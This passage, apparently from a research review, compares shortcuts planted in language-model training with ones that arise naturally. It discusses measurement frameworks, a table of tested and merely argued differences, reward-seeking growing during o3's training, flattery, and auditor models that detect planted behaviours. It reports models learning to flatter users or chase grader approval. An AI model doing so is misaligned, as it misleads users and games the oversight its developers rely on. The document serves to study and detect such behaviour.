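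The Price equation is true by definition for any update, so that agreement shows only that researchers can estimate the equation's terms accurately from samples. It doesn't show why an update favoured a trait, and Soubki and colleagues present the equation as a form of accounting that can't forecast the rest of a training run. They didn't try to interpret the 15 features, so none is a confirmed shortcut. They also trained only the layers above the one they measured, to keep the transmission term at zero, and concede that this may be impractical in real training.

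Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Its premise is that qualitative arguments dominate the debate about why models acquire bad traits, and that measurements would let researchers compare and test those arguments. The researchers checked the framework on several reinforcement-learning set-ups.

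This kind of measurement could serve some of the purpose for unplanted traits that a control model serves for planted ones. Suppose a model becomes more flattering during training. Developers would want to know whether flattering answers themselves earned more reward or whether flattery spread along with some other quality of good answers. The first problem calls for a better grader, and the second for more varied data. Developers would still need a way to score flattery, so someone has to suspect the trait before they can track it.

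### A point-by-point comparison

Researchers have tested how several differences between planted and unplanted shortcuts affect learning, but nearly always by varying a planted shortcut. They have often only argued, not tested, that ordinary training differs in the way they assume.

| Difference | Tested | Only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the correlation | Models rely less on a planted cue when it predicts the answer less well | Correlations in ordinary data are mostly weaker |
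| Number of competing cues | Strengths measured in pairs predict less well when six features compete | Ordinary data contain many more cues, and planted results still apply |
| Salience | Making a cue less prominent can nearly remove the shortcut | Unplanted cues are usually less prominent |
| Stage of training | Earlier goals affect later ones in mazes, and reward-seeking grew during o3's training | Short fine-tuning is an adequate substitute for a long training run |
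| Scale | Larger models resisted some planted cues and not others | Frontier models would respond to the same cues in the same way |
| Naming the proxy goal | Researchers can measure a goal they already suspect | The goals they suspect are the ones that matter |

Strength is the best-studied of these differences, but percentages from different experiments aren't directly comparable. A hint that was right half the time came to dominate the answers of Soubki and colleagues' small model, whereas a tag that matched the type of question 70% of the time had no effect on Yang and colleagues' search agent. This may be because the hint added more reward than the tag did. With four options, copying a hint that is right half the time gets twice as much reward as guessing, and the small model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The search agent could tell a factual question from a mathematical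 one by reading it, so the tag added nothing. A cue's effect probably depends on how much reward it adds for a model with a given set of skills, which nobody can look up for an unplanted correlation.

Competing cues also make planted and natural shortcuts harder to compare. Shaib and colleagues gave each type of fact exactly one sentence pattern in their planted data. In ordinary instruction data, vocabulary, length and formatting can vary together with the pattern, and a model may rely partly on each. The refusal experiment, in which exact phrases mattered more than grammar, shows how easily researchers can misidentify the cue a model is using.

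Experimenters also tend to choose salient cues, because they need to recognize the cues themselves. Features such as lying and harmfulness were weak competitors in the labelling contests, so an unplanted cue would not have to be especially prominent to beat them. Researchers have not measured how prominent cues are in real safety training.

The o3 results suggest that the length of training matters more than most planted experiments can reveal. The gap of 16 points at the early checkpoint might have looked minor, and it grew to 78 points only after much more reinforcement learning. A run as short as Yang and colleagues' 30 steps could miss a shortcut that develops this slowly.

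A model's scale may change which shortcuts it can learn as well as how strongly it uses them. Any model can learn to pick option A, but only one that knows something about how developers train and test it can aim at a grader's approval, so experiments on small models may never encounter this proxy goal. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that sufficiently diverse training favours reward-seeking, even if it was very rare to begin with, because reasoning about reward helps on many tasks while narrower habits help on only a few. No experiment on real models has confirmed this.

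The last difference seems the most serious. Without a planted cue, researchers have to guess the proxy goal before they can test for it, and the guess may be too specific. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would do about equally well in training. A model with a related motivation might pass a test for reward-seeking, or fail it for a different reason. A model's motivation can also vary with the situation. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on simple habits of pleasing users in chat but reason about graders when a coding task resembles its training.

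### Methods applied to both kinds

Some methods have been applied both to planted shortcuts and to cases where nothing was planted. Højmark and colleagues confirmed that their measure could identify the correct authority in models trained to defer to a known one, then applied it to o3. Soubki and colleagues used the same calculation for a planted hint and for unplanted internal features. Shaib and colleagues developed their test of sentence patterns on planted correlations before applying it to ordinary models. The o3 measurement is the most convincing of these because its two conditions differ only in what the documents describe, so o3 is compared with itself. The test of sentence patterns had no comparable control outside the planted data.

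All three methods measure shortcuts, but there is less evidence that a remedy works on both planted and naturally arising ones. Hu and colleagues tested GRAFT only with small models and simple monitors, and inoculation prompting requires developers to know the flaw in advance.

Rosu and Wang trained a small Claude model to audit models with behaviours planted through standing instructions. After this training, it scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it also improved at auditing models with behaviours planted by fine-tuning. Its skill therefore transferred from one way of planting to another, but in both cases somebody had chosen a behaviour that an investigator could describe. The training also had to include models with no planted behaviour, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. An auditor of ordinary models would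 face this problem constantly, since most of its suspicions would not correspond to a planted behaviour.

### How far can researchers extrapolate?

One argument for extrapolating from planted shortcuts to natural ones is that the training algorithm has no access to a correlation's origin. If a planted cue and an accidental one have the same statistics, are equally easy to extract and appear at the same point in training, training will update the model in the same way for both. Khaddaj and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about triggers and natural features in image data. On this argument, planted experiments are the right way to learn how the strength, salience and timing of a cue affect what a model learns. The sentence-pattern study gives the argument some support, because planting the suspected correlation in OLMo-2 produced the suspected failure.

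Researchers plant shortcuts that they can think of, describe and reverse. Developers find and remove many accidental shortcuts with those same properties, so the ones left in a released model are disproportionately those that nobody thought of or could easily test. A detector that finds 90% of planted shortcuts could therefore find a much smaller share of those. Making the planted shortcuts more realistic wouldn't correct this bias, because it comes from how researchers choose which ones to plant.

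The first argument supports claims about causes, such as the claim that a more informative cue is more likely to displace the intended skill. The second undermines estimates of how common shortcuts are and how reliably auditors can find them. Reward-seeking limits even the causal claims, because adding correctly graded counterexamples, the standard remedy in planted experiments, may not reduce it.

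Researchers could test whether an unplanted shortcut causes a failure by training a control model without it. OLMo's training data are public, so they could rewrite the instructions until every sentence pattern and stock phrase appeared equally often in every subject, repeat the instruction training, and test both models on the same prompts. If the retrained model kept refusing harmful requests whatever phrase came first, the correlation between phrasing and subject in the original data would be the likely cause of the original model's failures. If the retrained model still failed, the sentence patterns were probably never the shortcut, and the planted experiment had produced the same failure from a different cause.
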